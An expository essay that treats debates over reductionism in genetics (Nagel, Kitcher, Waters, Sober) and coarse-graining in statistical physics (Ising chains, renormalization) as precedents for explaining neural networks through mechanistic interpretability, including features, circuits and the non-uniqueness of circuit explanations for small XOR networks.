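# Reductionism in Molecular Biology and Statistical Physics as a Precedent for Neural Network Interpretability

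## What reductionism claims, and why it matters for explaining neural networks

Reductionism in science is a family of claims: that a complex thing is nothing more than its simpler parts, that scientists should study it through those parts, or that knowledge of the parts explains the whole. Since the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers have argued about it mainly over biology, asking how much of what an organism does follows from its molecules. Physicists have long argued about when a theory may ignore atoms. The same issue now arises for artificial neural networks, the programs behind ChatGPT and most other current AI. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network, but not the program that results. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to find out what training has produced by locating parts inside the network and working out what each one does.

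Researchers disagree about whether they can explain a trained network by identifying its parts and their connections, or whether they need higher-level theories stated in averages and general laws. Both sides cite the same older sciences. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) compares networks to the weather, living things and human minds, which scientists mostly study from the top down, and concludes that the search for mechanisms is probably a mistake. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) also calls for a theory of coarse statistics, modelled on physics, but expects it to work alongside mechanistic interpretability, which it calls the biology of deep learning (the training of networks with many layers). The two texts thus draw opposing lessons about mechanistic interpretability from biology. Judging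 between them requires some vocabulary from biology and physics, and a rule for when a precedent counts.

### The parts of a neural network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. In a language model the input numbers stand for a piece of text, and the output numbers give the likelihood of each possible next word or word fragment. In between sit the neurons, small units that all do much the same thing. Each takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ from earlier units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ:

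a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of σ turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output a is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input.

Training finds the weights. It starts from random values, measures how badly the network does on example data (this measure is the loss, L), and shifts all the weights slightly so as to lower it:

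θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ is all the weights, t is the step number, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. The rule doesn't refer to any parts of the network that a person would recognise.

Some turn up anyway. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe early studies that found single neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But many neurons respond strongly to several things that look unrelated to a human reader. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and they are the main reason why the field stopped treating the neuron as its natural unit. It now looks for features, meaning properties of the input that a network represents internally, such as the language of a text or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. The usual assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction.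 If a layer has d neurons, its activations form a list h of d numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of d dimensions, and h is then roughly a sum of feature directions φ, each with its own strength α:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" both for a property in the world and for the pattern inside the network that encodes it. What a network represents and how it does so are separate questions, so it helps to keep "feature" for the property and call the internal pattern a direction.

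A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. The superposition hypothesis says that networks use such overlapping directions to represent more features than they have neurons. This would explain polysemantic neurons, since each neuron would have to help encode several features. The hypothesis remains unproven, and Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons to represent each feature separately. The most popular tool for separating the directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model that researchers train to rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in that dictionary is called a latent, and it may or may not match a feature that the network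 uses.

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is a circuit that completes repeated sequences, such as by predicting C after the text A B C A B. In a small two-layer network, researchers found that two attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another, do this together. The earlier head copies information about each item to the next position, so the position of C carries information about B. At the second B, the later head uses that information to find the position of C and makes the model more likely to predict C.

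To test such an explanation, researchers use ablation, which means removing or silencing a part to see what changes. If the behaviour gets worse, the part was necessary for it. To find out whether the circuit is also sufficient, they leave it intact, replace the activations in the rest of the network with those from an unrelated or corrupted input, and check whether the behaviour persists.

### Genes and proteins

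DNA is a long chain molecule built from four kinds of chemical unit, usually written as letters, and their order matters. A gene is a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes some product, most often a protein. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids. These chains fold into particular shapes and perform most of the functions in a cell, such as carrying oxygen and speeding up chemical reactions. Versions of a gene with different letters are called alleles.

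To make a protein, a cell first copies a gene into RNA, a molecule related to DNA, in a step called transcription. It then assembles the protein from the copy. A liver cell and a nerve cell in the same body carry almost identical DNA and differ largely in which genes they transcribe, and how much. Cells control this partly through transcription factors, proteins that bind DNA and raise or lower the activity of particular genes. Because transcription factors are also made from genes, genes regulate one another. Biologists draw these interactions as a network of nodes and arrows that looks much like an interpretability researcher's circuit diagram, though the resemblance alone doesn't show that the two systems work alike.

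Biologists can trace sickle cell disease from a single letter of DNA to a patient's pain with few gaps. The sickle allele differs from the common one by one letter in the gene for a component of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. This change puts one wrong amino acid into the protein. Haemoglobin molecules with that amino acid stick together when they release their oxygen, and the red cells stiffen into crescents that block small blood vessels, causing pain.

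### Three claims under one name

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* separates three things that people mean by reduction.

- **Ontological reduction** is the claim that a system consists of nothing but its lower-level parts and their interactions. An organism, on this view, is molecules interacting.
- **Methodological reduction** is the advice to study a system at the lowest level possible.
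- **Epistemic reduction** means deriving or explaining the knowledge of one science from that of a lower-level science, as when someone explains a rule of heredity from the chemistry of DNA. Philosophers have set out formal conditions for this and fought over them, mostly with genetics as the test case.

In its usual form, the ontological claim is that each particular event, such as a memory in one person's brain, is some physical process. It does not require every memory of the same kind to be the same kind of physical process, which is a much stronger thesis.

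None of the three kinds of reduction straightforwardly entails another. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson, 2026), a paper on the search for the physical traces of memory, mentions a flock of starlings, which can illustrate the point. The flock consists of starlings and their interactions, so ontological reduction holds. An ornithologist who accepts this may still prefer to film whole flocks, because a bird alone in a cage does not wheel about with ten thousand others. A colleague might follow the methodological advice and measure how far a single starling sees and how fast it reacts, yet still be unable to explain the flock's turns. Filming whole flocks, meanwhile, might reveal a rule for how each bird adjusts to its neighbours, from which the flock's movement follows. That would be an epistemic reduction reached by studying the whole. Finally, someone who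 suspects that flocks have some property over and above the birds can still measure single starlings and use the neighbour rule, because both are useful. The paper explicitly allows for this last combination. Its own position on memory research is that low-level experiments are indispensable and that explanation purely in low-level terms is premature.

Hardly anyone in either field now disputes the ontological claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the default stance among biologists and philosophers, and treats vitalism, the belief in forces of life outside physics and chemistry, as largely of historical interest. Even critics of reductionism tend to accept the claim up front. *The success-failure inversion in modern medicine*, for instance, accepts ontological reduction without qualification but rejects the idea that the lowest level always gives the adequate explanation.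 According to *So what do we really mean when we say that systems biology is holistic?*, objections from holists, who hold that systems need to be studied as wholes, faded for some fifty years because experiments in molecular biology kept succeeding. The objections came back with systems biology, which grew out of large-scale data on whole genomes and their products.

There is even less to dispute for neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know a network's every weight, can compute its output for any input, and can precisely alter any number inside it, yet still do not understand the system. Simon and colleagues similarly attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity.

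Explanation and research strategy remain in dispute. One option is a component-level explanation, which explains the system through the roles and connections of its parts. The other is a higher-level theory, which uses collective variables or organising principles and leaves out most facts about individual parts. Connections matter as much as parts in a component-level explanation. McKenzie (2025) notes in *Emergence* that diamond and graphite are both made of carbon atoms, but diamond is hard and clear while graphite is soft and black because the atoms interact differently.

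A component-level explanation need not start at the lowest level. In a neural network, that level, short of the electronics, consists of single multiplications, and few interpretability researchers try to explain anything there. They look for features and circuits, which are higher-level components. Williams and colleagues argue more generally that no single level is the mechanistic one. A neuron firing in a brain is a simple component of one mechanism, and it is also a mechanism itself, with ion channels opening and closing inside it. For this reason, they think interpretability researchers can dismiss the charge of reductionism. AI Frontiers, which makes the charge, recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons, which also involves looking inside the network. The two positions are closer than their labels suggest, but they differ over whether breaking such patterns into components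 with separate roles will be worth the effort. Interpretability researchers also differ among themselves, since some want a complete account and others would accept partial ones that work.

### When a precedent counts as evidence

Methodological reduction works better for some diseases than for others. *Redefining cancer research for therapeutic breakthroughs* reports that it has been very successful with sickle cell disease and other disorders caused by one mutation in one gene, but argues that it cannot fully explain schizophrenia or cancer. The patients are the same species and their cells run on the same chemistry, but the causes of their diseases are arranged differently. *The success-failure inversion in modern medicine* describes the successful strategy as the search for a single node whose removal is necessary, and nearly sufficient, to stop the disease, and argues that this suits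 one class of disease and not another. A doctor therefore shouldn't expect a method that explains sickle cell disease to explain schizophrenia just because both are human illnesses that run in families.

The same goes for reasoning from cells or gases to neural networks. In each precedent, a method succeeded or failed because of some property of the system it was applied to, and the precedent bears on a network only if the network shares that property. Showing this takes evidence that the property produced the outcome in the original case and that the network has it. AI Frontiers points out that meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere. They do not need to, because air molecules are so numerous and so alike that averages such as temperature and pressure provide most of the information needed for a forecast. Only work on networks can show whether neurons with individually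 trained weights can be averaged to the same effect. The answer may differ between parts of a network, as it does between diseases of one body.

Four properties matter in comparisons of this kind, and the simplest is the number of parts. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes. The weights of an advanced AI model take up terabytes, and AI Frontiers doubts that anyone could condense them into an explanation a person can grasp without losing the rare cases that matter most for safety. But having many parts doesn't necessarily make a system hard to explain. A grain of salt has more atoms than any network has weights, yet its structure is easy to describe. The number of different kinds of part also matters.

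The strength of the interactions also matters. McKenzie argues that large systems often form modules at a middle scale, which interact only weakly with one another, and that finding this scale is a key step in understanding them. Where such modules exist, scientists can study each one more or less by itself. AI Frontiers draws the opposite lesson from weak interactions. It argues that complex systems have countless weak connections among huge numbers of parts, so no short list of parts accounts for what happens. Both can be right about different systems, depending largely on whether the weak links run between tightly bound groups or are spread evenly across all the parts. Redundancy also makes ablations harder to interpret. AI Frontiers reports that models often keep most of their behaviour after losing entire layers, so an ablation that changes nothing may mean that the part was idle or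 that other parts compensated for its loss.

It makes sense to ask what a heart is for because natural selection kept the variants that pumped well. A gas has no history of selection, so it makes no sense to ask what one of its molecules is for. Training gives networks a comparable history, and Simon and colleagues suggest that the mechanisms in a trained network may make most sense in light of the process that formed them, as biologists say of organisms and evolution. But natural selection works through the survival and reproduction of whole organisms, on mutations that arise regardless of whether they help, whereas the training rule computes which way to move each weight. A precedent from biology may therefore carry over to networks if it depends only on parts having functions, but not if it depends on how evolution in particular builds things.

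Networks differ most from cells and brains in the last property, access for measurement. Researchers can record every activation, repeat an experiment exactly and change one number at a time, while biologists work with noisy instruments on samples that die. If a component-level programme in biology failed for lack of data, that is little evidence that a similar programme would fail for networks, though a failure that persisted with complete data would be much stronger evidence.

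## Theory: was Mendelian genetics reduced to molecular biology?

Genetics became the main test case for epistemic reduction because geneticists had a working theory of heredity before anyone knew what genes are made of. By the 1910s they could predict the offspring of many crosses. James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, and over the next few decades molecular biologists worked out how cells copy genes and make proteins from them. If a theory of the parts ever replaces a higher-level theory in biology, it should have done so here. Yet philosophers came to treat genetics as the standard case of a failed reduction and applied the lesson to other sciences, as Waters (1990) observed in *Why the Anti-reductionist Consensus Won't Survive the Case of Classical Mendelian Genetics*. Patricia Churchland used the lesson to argue that neuroscience would eliminate today's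 psychology, and Patricia Kitcher to argue that psychology would stay independent.

The older theory, classical genetics, grew out of Gregor Mendel's work on peas and matured in Thomas Hunt Morgan's studies of fruit flies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics* illustrates it with a cross between red-eyed female and purple-eyed male flies, whose offspring all had red eyes. A fly's genes come in pairs, one on each of two matching chromosomes, the structures that contain a cell's DNA. Each parent passes on one gene from each pair. The mothers had two copies of the normal allele and the fathers had two copies of the purple one, so every offspring received one of each. The offspring had red eyes because the normal allele is dominant and the purple one is recessive, meaning that purple eyes appear only in flies with two purple alleles.

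This explanation doesn't require knowing what the alleles are made of or how they produce eye colour. In his Nobel lecture, quoted in The Philosophers' Magazine, Morgan said that it made no difference to genetic experiments whether the gene was a hypothetical unit or a material particle.

### Nagel's conditions and Schaffner's amendment

The philosopher Ernest Nagel published the classic account of reduction in 1961. He treated a theory as a set of statements, including laws, and set two conditions for reducing an old theory to a new one. Derivability requires that the laws of the old theory follow logically from the new one. Connectability requires that every essential term of the old theory either occur in the new one or be linked to its terms by a statement that philosophers call a bridge principle.

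Nagel had physics in mind. Mechanics can show that a gas of N molecules with average kinetic energy E, in a container of volume V, exerts a pressure p such that

pV = (2/3)NE

The older gas law relates pressure to temperature T, with k a constant:

pV = NkT

The word "temperature" does not occur in mechanics. With the bridge principle E = (3/2)kT, however, the gas law follows by substitution.

Genetics fits this pattern badly, partly because Mendel's laws have exceptions. A true theory cannot entail a false one, so molecular biology cannot entail Mendel's laws as they stand. In 1969, Kenneth Schaffner therefore proposed deriving a corrected version of the old theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he required only a strong analogy between the original and corrected versions, without saying how strong. David Hull and Michael Ruse objected that enough correction replaces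 the old theory with a new one.

Hull also attacked connectability, arguing that the links between classical and molecular terms are many-to-many. The same allele can produce different traits in organisms that differ in their other genes, so one molecular item corresponds to many higher-level ones. Different molecular mechanisms can also produce the same coat colour. This is an example of multiple realization, in which different lower-level arrangements produce the same higher-level property or process.

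Schaffner tried to show that bridge principles were still possible, using dominance as his example. Put simply, he proposed that allele a is dominant over allele b if two copies of a's DNA sequence lead to one protein, two copies of b's sequence lead to another, and one copy of each leads to the first protein. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this describes how one particular allele dominates another. A bridge principle for "dominant" would have to cover every molecular route to dominance, which would make it a long list of conditions joined by "or".

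### Laws of inheritance

Philip Kitcher made the most detailed case against reduction. Kitcher (1984), in *1953 and all That. A Tale of Two Sciences*, argued that even a loosened version of Nagel's account commits the reductionist to three theses, and that all of them are false:

- **R1.** Classical genetics has general laws of how genes pass from one generation to the next, and these are what the reductionist derives.
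- **R2.** Bridge principles can link its distinctive vocabulary, such as "gene" and "dominant", to the vocabulary of molecular biology.
- **R3.** Deriving the laws of transmission from molecular biology would explain why they hold.

The best candidate for a law is Mendel's second, which says that genes at different places on the chromosomes pass to the offspring independently of one another. Eggs and sperm, collectively gametes, form in a kind of cell division called meiosis, and each receives one chromosome from every pair. Take an organism with alleles A and a on one pair of chromosomes and B and b on another. A gamete has a chance of 1/2 of receiving A and a chance of 1/2 of receiving B. Because the two pairs separate independently, the chances multiply:

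P(AB) = P(Ab) = P(aB) = P(ab) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

The law fails for genes that lie close together on one chromosome, since these tend to travel together. Suppose that A and B sit on one chromosome and a and b on its partner. Partner chromosomes swap pieces before they separate, and if a fraction r of the gametes ends up with a new combination, then

P(AB) = P(ab) = (1 − r)/2 and P(Ab) = P(aB) = r/2

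With r = 0.1, the four types make up 45, 45, 5 and 5 per cent of the gametes.

A reductionist could restrict the law to genes on different chromosomes. Even that version has exceptions, but Kitcher accepts them because many sciences use approximate laws. He objects that geneticists stopped needing the law. Once they could follow chromosomes, they could work out the gametes for any case from first principles, including genes on the same chromosome and organisms with extra sets of chromosomes. So students of genetics learn a way of solving problems. They propose which genes matter, how the alleles affect the trait, how the chromosomes pass to the gametes and which individuals carry which alleles. Then they calculate the expected offspring and compare them with the real ones.

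If that is right, classical genetics has no short list of laws to derive from molecular biology. This is a bigger problem for Nagel's picture of theories than for reductionism, because molecular biology might still explain why the geneticists' method works.

### Genes in molecular terms

Kitcher next supposes that there are laws after all, and looks for a bridge principle of the form "x is a gene if and only if x is M", where M is some molecular description. M can't be a length, because some stretches of DNA of any given length are genes and others aren't. M can't be the presence of signals that start and stop transcription either, because cells do not transcribe every gene. In the gut bacterium *E. coli*, for instance, one regulatory stretch of DNA binds a protein that blocks the transcription of neighbouring genes.

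A reductionist couldn't get a law by describing every gene that has existed or will exist and joining the descriptions with "or". The list would be finite, but it would leave out genes that might have arisen and didn't, and a law has to hold for those too. A weaker statement, such as "every gene consists of DNA or RNA", is true but doesn't help with the derivation, because plenty of DNA belongs to no gene and nobody has a law for how all DNA passes to the gametes.

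Alex Rosenberg made a related argument in 1985, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Many genes contribute to red eye pigment through branching and redundant chemical pathways, so a molecular description of "the gene for red eyes" would be too complicated to explain anything in practice.

Waters replied that classical geneticists had never supposed otherwise. Alfred Sturtevant, one of Morgan's students, wrote that a single gene makes the difference between red and white eyes, but that making red takes at least five genes and probably many more. He concluded that no one should identify a given gene with the red colour. The relation between genes and traits is therefore about as complex in classical genetics as in molecular biology. Classical geneticists kept their explanations simple by explaining differences in traits. They relied on what Waters calls the difference principle: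 within a given genetic and environmental context, a difference in a gene causes a uniform difference in a trait.

Molecular biologists routinely find these differences in DNA. For example, Mendel bred peas with round and wrinkled seeds, and in a 1990 paper that Waters cites, Bhattacharyya and colleagues traced the wrinkling to an insertion in the gene for an enzyme that helps build starch.

Waters's reply shows that the difference between two alleles, which explains the results of a cross, has a molecular counterpart that biologists can find case by case. It does not supply the general molecular definition of a gene that Kitcher asked for, and biologists' own definitions have kept changing. Nagel wanted a stronger link than these case-by-case matches, but explaining a particular inheritance pattern doesn't require one.

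### Meiosis without molecules

Finally, Kitcher grants the reductionist both the laws and the bridge principles, and asks whether the derivation would explain anything. Each of the four gamete types makes up a quarter of the total because chromosomes line up in pairs before the cell divides, one member of each pair goes to each gamete, and the way one pair separates has no influence on how another does. Kitcher considers this a complete explanation. One can go on to ask why the pairs separate independently. They do so because chromosomes move toward opposite ends of the spindle, a system of threads, and nothing about the spindle steers all the chromosomes from the mother to the same end. Questions about how the spindle forms lead into chemistry. But the facts that answer these later questions do not improve the answer to the first, and adding them all would make the relevant fact harder to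 see.

Kitcher then places meiosis in a broader class he calls PS-processes, short for pair separation, in which some force splits paired things so that one member of each pair goes to each descendant. A person who divides a red pair and a blue pair of gloves between two boxes, tossing a coin for each pair, also gets each of the four combinations a quarter of the time. The ratios don't depend on the materials or the forces, which in some cases could even be gravity. Such processes have nothing in common at the molecular level, so a molecular derivation cannot show that the ratios arise because meiosis is a PS-process. Kitcher insists that the limits of human brains are not the reason, since even an unlimited intellect would miss this fact if it worked only with molecular categories.

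Philosophers call this the "gory details" objection, and Waters thought Kitcher had picked a poor example for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the molecular machinery for pairing and separating chromosomes is remarkably uniform from yeast to humans, and that biologists' findings about it do not involve gravity or nuclear forces. A molecular account of meiosis would therefore apply to nearly as many organisms as the chromosomal account.

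This removes most of the multiple realization from the example, but part of the argument remains. If a different protein did the same job in the spindle, the four gamete types would still come out at a quarter each, so the protein's identity is irrelevant to explaining that ratio, though it may be relevant to other questions. Kitcher mentions an allele in house mice that is found in about 95 per cent of the sperm of males with one copy, where fair separation predicts half. Explaining the excess requires a further fact about that allele or its effects.

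Waters pointed out that dominance is a better case of multiple realization. Classical geneticists treat all complete dominance alike, but several different mechanisms produce it. People with one sickle allele and one normal allele are usually healthy because they make enough normal haemoglobin. In other cases, a mutant allele is dominant because its faulty protein interferes with the normal one. Kitcher holds that the most unified explanation is always the best. By that standard, "this allele is dominant" would be objectively better than an account of how the allele produces its effect, and Waters took that as a reason to reject the standard.

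### Generality and depth

Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, denies that explanations fall on a single scale from worse to better. He discusses the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of a 15/16-inch cubical peg that fits through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across. Putnam held that the sizes and shapes explain this, and that a description of the peg's molecules either doesn't explain it or explains it terribly. Sober answers that giving more detail than someone wants is different from failing to explain. Citing the peg's green colour would fail to explain the result because colour, unlike the molecules, has no influence on whether the peg goes through.

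His second example is about smoking. Suppose that cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, and that the probability of cancer is p₁ for smokers who inhale one and p₂ for smokers who inhale the other. If s₁ and s₂ are the shares of smokers who inhale each, the overall probability is a weighted average:

P(cancer given smoking) = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂

Suppose smokers who inhale one carcinogen have a 20 per cent chance of cancer, and those who inhale another have a 10 per cent chance. If half of smokers inhale each, the average is 15 per cent. If manufacturers changed their tobacco so that three quarters of smokers inhaled the weaker carcinogen, the average would fall to 12.5 per cent, although the effect of each carcinogen would be the same. "Smoking causes cancer" is the more general statement because it covers both groups. A statement about one carcinogen gives a more accurate probability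 for a smoker who inhales it, and might also be relevant to treatment if the two substances tended to cause different tumours. Sober calls these two virtues generality and depth, and argues that no objective rule ranks one above the other.

Sober also rejects the objection that reduction turns laws into lists. Jerry Fodor had argued that a law such as "all P are Q" becomes, in lower-level terms, "anything that is A₁ or A₂ or A₃ is B₁ or B₂ or B₃", and that such a list is not a law. Sober replies that the law that water at a certain pressure boils above 100°C also covers a list of cases (101°C, 102°C and so on). If each Aᵢ leads to the corresponding Bᵢ, and these are all the ways of being P and Q, that explains why all P are Q. He allows that a higher-level science may describe a pattern for which the lower-level science has no good term, though describing a pattern is different from explaining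 it.

Sober disagrees with Kitcher about why unification matters. He accepts that a theory's unity can be a reason to believe it, but argues that once people believe both the chromosome account and the molecular account, their choice between them depends on what they want to know. This view fits the genetic cases better than a general preference for either level. Chromosomes are enough to explain why four gamete types are equally common, but a doctor treating sickle cell disease needs to know what is wrong with the haemoglobin.

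### From theories to mechanisms

Philosophers of biology have since largely given up trying to derive one whole theory from another. Schaffner himself conceded that carrying out the derivation would be peripheral to the progress of molecular genetics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the debate has moved to explanatory reduction, in which scientists explain a particular phenomenon by the interactions of its parts. Such an explanation requires neither laws nor a complete theory. It also lets researchers treat most of the organism as fixed background, whereas a strict derivation would have to specify every molecule that had any effect.

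Many philosophers now describe such explanations as accounts of mechanisms, meaning organised parts whose activities produce a regular result. In Lindley Darden's version, classical and molecular genetics deal with successive mechanisms in one long process. Classical geneticists explained how alleles get from parent to offspring, with chromosomes as the working parts. They did not explain how genes are copied or how they affect traits, and molecular biologists later supplied those mechanisms.

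Baetu, in *Mechanism schemas and the relationship between biological theories*, argues that this division of labour is too simple, because molecular findings also correct the classical explanations. Geneticists traditionally tested whether two recessive mutations affect the same gene by crossing the mutants. If the offspring are normal, each parent must have supplied a working copy of the gene that was defective in the other, so the mutations lie in different genes. Baetu imagines a chemical pathway that needs three enzymes, each with its own gene. One of these genes never mutates in the population under study. The products of the other two work only when joined together, so crossing their mutants gives abnormal offspring, as if both mutations were in the same gene. A geneticist relying on crosses alone would count one gene, but biochemistry would reveal three. The general scheme of alleles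 passed on with chromosomes remains, but molecular findings change the details of the explanation.

Even so, some explanations are hard to build up from parts. The philosopher Marie Kaiser requires a fully reductive explanation to use only lower-level parts inside the system and to represent each one in isolation from its original complex context. The explanation of sickle cell disease comes close to this standard, but Kitcher considers the case unusual because a red blood cell is, for this purpose, little more than a sack of haemoglobin. A biologist can compare cells with different haemoglobin and ignore how the body develops. Most mutations, however, act on a growing embryo. Kitcher describes one that alters a protein and thereby changes the shape of certain cells. Cells that normally touch are now separated, so a signal fails to cross the gap, genes on the far side stay off, and the limb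 grows wrongly. In his view, the gap between the cells explains why the genes are inactive, whatever molecules are involved.

Rosenberg (1997), in *Reductionism Redux*, drew the opposite conclusion from embryos. Before a fruit fly's egg is fertilised, neighbouring cells deposit RNA from a gene called *bicoid* at its front end. The protein made from this RNA spreads backwards and becomes more dilute with distance. Its concentration switches about twenty-five other genes on or off, which starts to divide the body into segments. Rosenberg argued that older embryologists had only described the regular sequence of stages, and that molecular biologists were the first to explain it. His example shows that a higher-level regularity may explain very little. But the explanation still depends on how concentration varies along the egg, which is a fact about the arrangement of many molecules rather than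 about any single one. It therefore mixes levels much as Kitcher's limb example does, although it includes more of the chemistry.

### Many explanations of one network

Anyone who applies this debate to neural networks has to say what the higher-level theory would be. Geneticists already had one, supported by thousands of crosses and by what they saw under the microscope. Nobody has a comparable theory of what goes on inside a trained network. Interpretability researchers usually propose a small theory for one behaviour at a time, in the form of an algorithm that the network supposedly carries out. They connect the algorithm to the network by claiming that certain activations stand for certain variables in it, and this claim serves as a bridge principle.

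Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, make this precise and test whether it leads to a unique explanation. Let h be the activations of some neurons and τ a mapping that translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables, here 0 or 1. The mapping is consistent if the order of computing and translating makes no difference:

τ(network step applied to h) = algorithm step applied to τ(h)

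This condition serves much the same purpose as derivability, because it requires each step of the algorithm to follow from what the network does, given the translation.

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, a function of two inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough to search exhaustively for circuits. Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two directions. Starting from circuits, they ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

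Starting from algorithms, they tested two ways of building XOR out of simpler operations. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second. To see whether the network used an algorithm, they changed one of the algorithm's intermediate values to what it would be for a different input, made the corresponding change to the network's activations, and compared the outputs. Across the two algorithms, they found 159 placements in the network that matched perfectly, with at least one for each algorithm.

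The problem grew with the size of the network. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which they found no explanation. None of the networks had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement of an algorithm. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because in this series they tested only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

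Many higher-level accounts fit this one network, whose weights are known, and the tests do not determine which account to accept. This is underdetermination rather than multiple realization, in which many different arrangements of parts produce one higher-level property, as several mechanisms produce dominance. XOR is multiply realizable, since two networks could compute it by different algorithms. Some of the placements may reflect real redundancy, if the network contains the same computation more than once, but passing the tests does not establish that.

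The result is awkward for interpretability because missing data cannot explain it. The researchers lacked a test strict enough to choose between the accounts, and preferring the circuit with the fewest parts did not single one out either. The task may be partly responsible. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a proposed gate has to be right in at most four cases, and many wrong proposals will pass. Consistent with this, the number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, although it stopped falling after about four gates. A large language model has vastly more parts than these networks but also vastly more behaviour to account for, and the experiment does not show which difference has the larger effect on the number of explanations.

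How much the lack of a unique explanation matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be content with any account that allows this. That is reasonable as long as the rival accounts give the same predictions for the cases of interest. Their predictions may differ for untried inputs, and anyone who relies on the network's behaviour there needs to know which account is right. In Baetu's example, the crosses could not distinguish one gene from three, and biochemical evidence settled the question. The nearest equivalent for a network is to test new inputs or interventions for which the rival algorithms give different predictions.

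## Limit theories: what statistical physics leaves out and why it can

Nobody has a general theory of what goes on inside a trained neural network, but physicists have long had such theories for gases and magnets. These theories describe enormous numbers of particles with a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, and leave out almost every fact about any one particle. Some researchers hope to describe neural networks in the same way. Whether they can depends on why physicists can safely ignore those facts.

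A gas presses on the wall of its container because molecules keep hitting the wall, each giving it an unpredictable push. The total of N independent pushes grows in proportion to N, but its random variation grows only in proportion to √N, so the relative variation is about 1/√N. For a hundred collisions that is 10 per cent, and for 10²⁰ it is one part in ten billion. The averaging works because no single molecule contributes much and because the molecules move almost independently of one another. Physicists derive the ideal gas law in the limit of infinitely many particles, as Simon and colleagues note, yet the law accurately describes finite amounts of real gas.

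In a magnet, the parts are not independent. Each atom in a piece of iron acts like a tiny magnet, called a spin, and tends to line up with its neighbours. The Ising model is a stripped-down version in which every spin s is either +1 (up) or −1 (down) and interacts only with the spins next to it. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to

exp(K × the sum of sᵢsⱼ over all neighbouring pairs)

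where K = J/kT. Here J is the strength of the interaction, T is the temperature and k is a constant, so K is large when the magnet is cold. In two or three dimensions, the model has a critical temperature below which most spins point the same way. Many scientists doubted that such short-range interactions could produce order over long distances until Lars Onsager published an exact solution of the two-dimensional model in 1944, according to McKenzie.

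Mean-field theory simplifies the problem by replacing each spin's neighbours with their average. It predicts a critical temperature even for a one-dimensional chain of spins, which has none. In two and three dimensions it correctly predicts a transition but gets the numbers wrong, because close to the critical temperature distant spins fluctuate together, so their fluctuations no longer cancel as those in a gas do.

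### Removing every second spin

A better method is coarse-graining, which replaces many microscopic variables with fewer collective ones while keeping the behaviour of interest. For a chain of Ising spins, one can do this exactly by removing every second spin. MIT's lecture notes *Position Space Renormalization Group* and Singh and Singh's *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (2024) both work through the calculation.

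Take three neighbouring spins, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and add up the weights for both directions of the middle one. If the outer spins point the same way, s₂ agrees with both of them or with neither, and the total is e²ᴷ + e⁻²ᴷ. If they point in opposite ways, s₂ always agrees with exactly one of them, and the total is 2. Now remove s₂ and let s₁ and s₃ interact directly with strength K′. To keep their statistics the same, K′ has to satisfy

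e^(K′) / e^(−K′) = (e²ᴷ + e⁻²ᴷ) / 2

which simplifies to

tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

The quantity tanh K is the correlation between neighbouring spins. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. For K = 1 it is 0.76. Removing every second spin, which amounts to viewing the chain from twice as far away, squares the correlation to 0.58, which corresponds to K′ = 0.66. A second round brings the interaction down to 0.35, and a third brings it to 0.11.

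This rule leaves two values of K unchanged, zero and infinity, which physicists call fixed points. Every other K shrinks towards zero, so from far enough away any chain above absolute zero looks like a set of independent spins and cannot be a magnet. Physicists can establish this without working out what any particular spin does.

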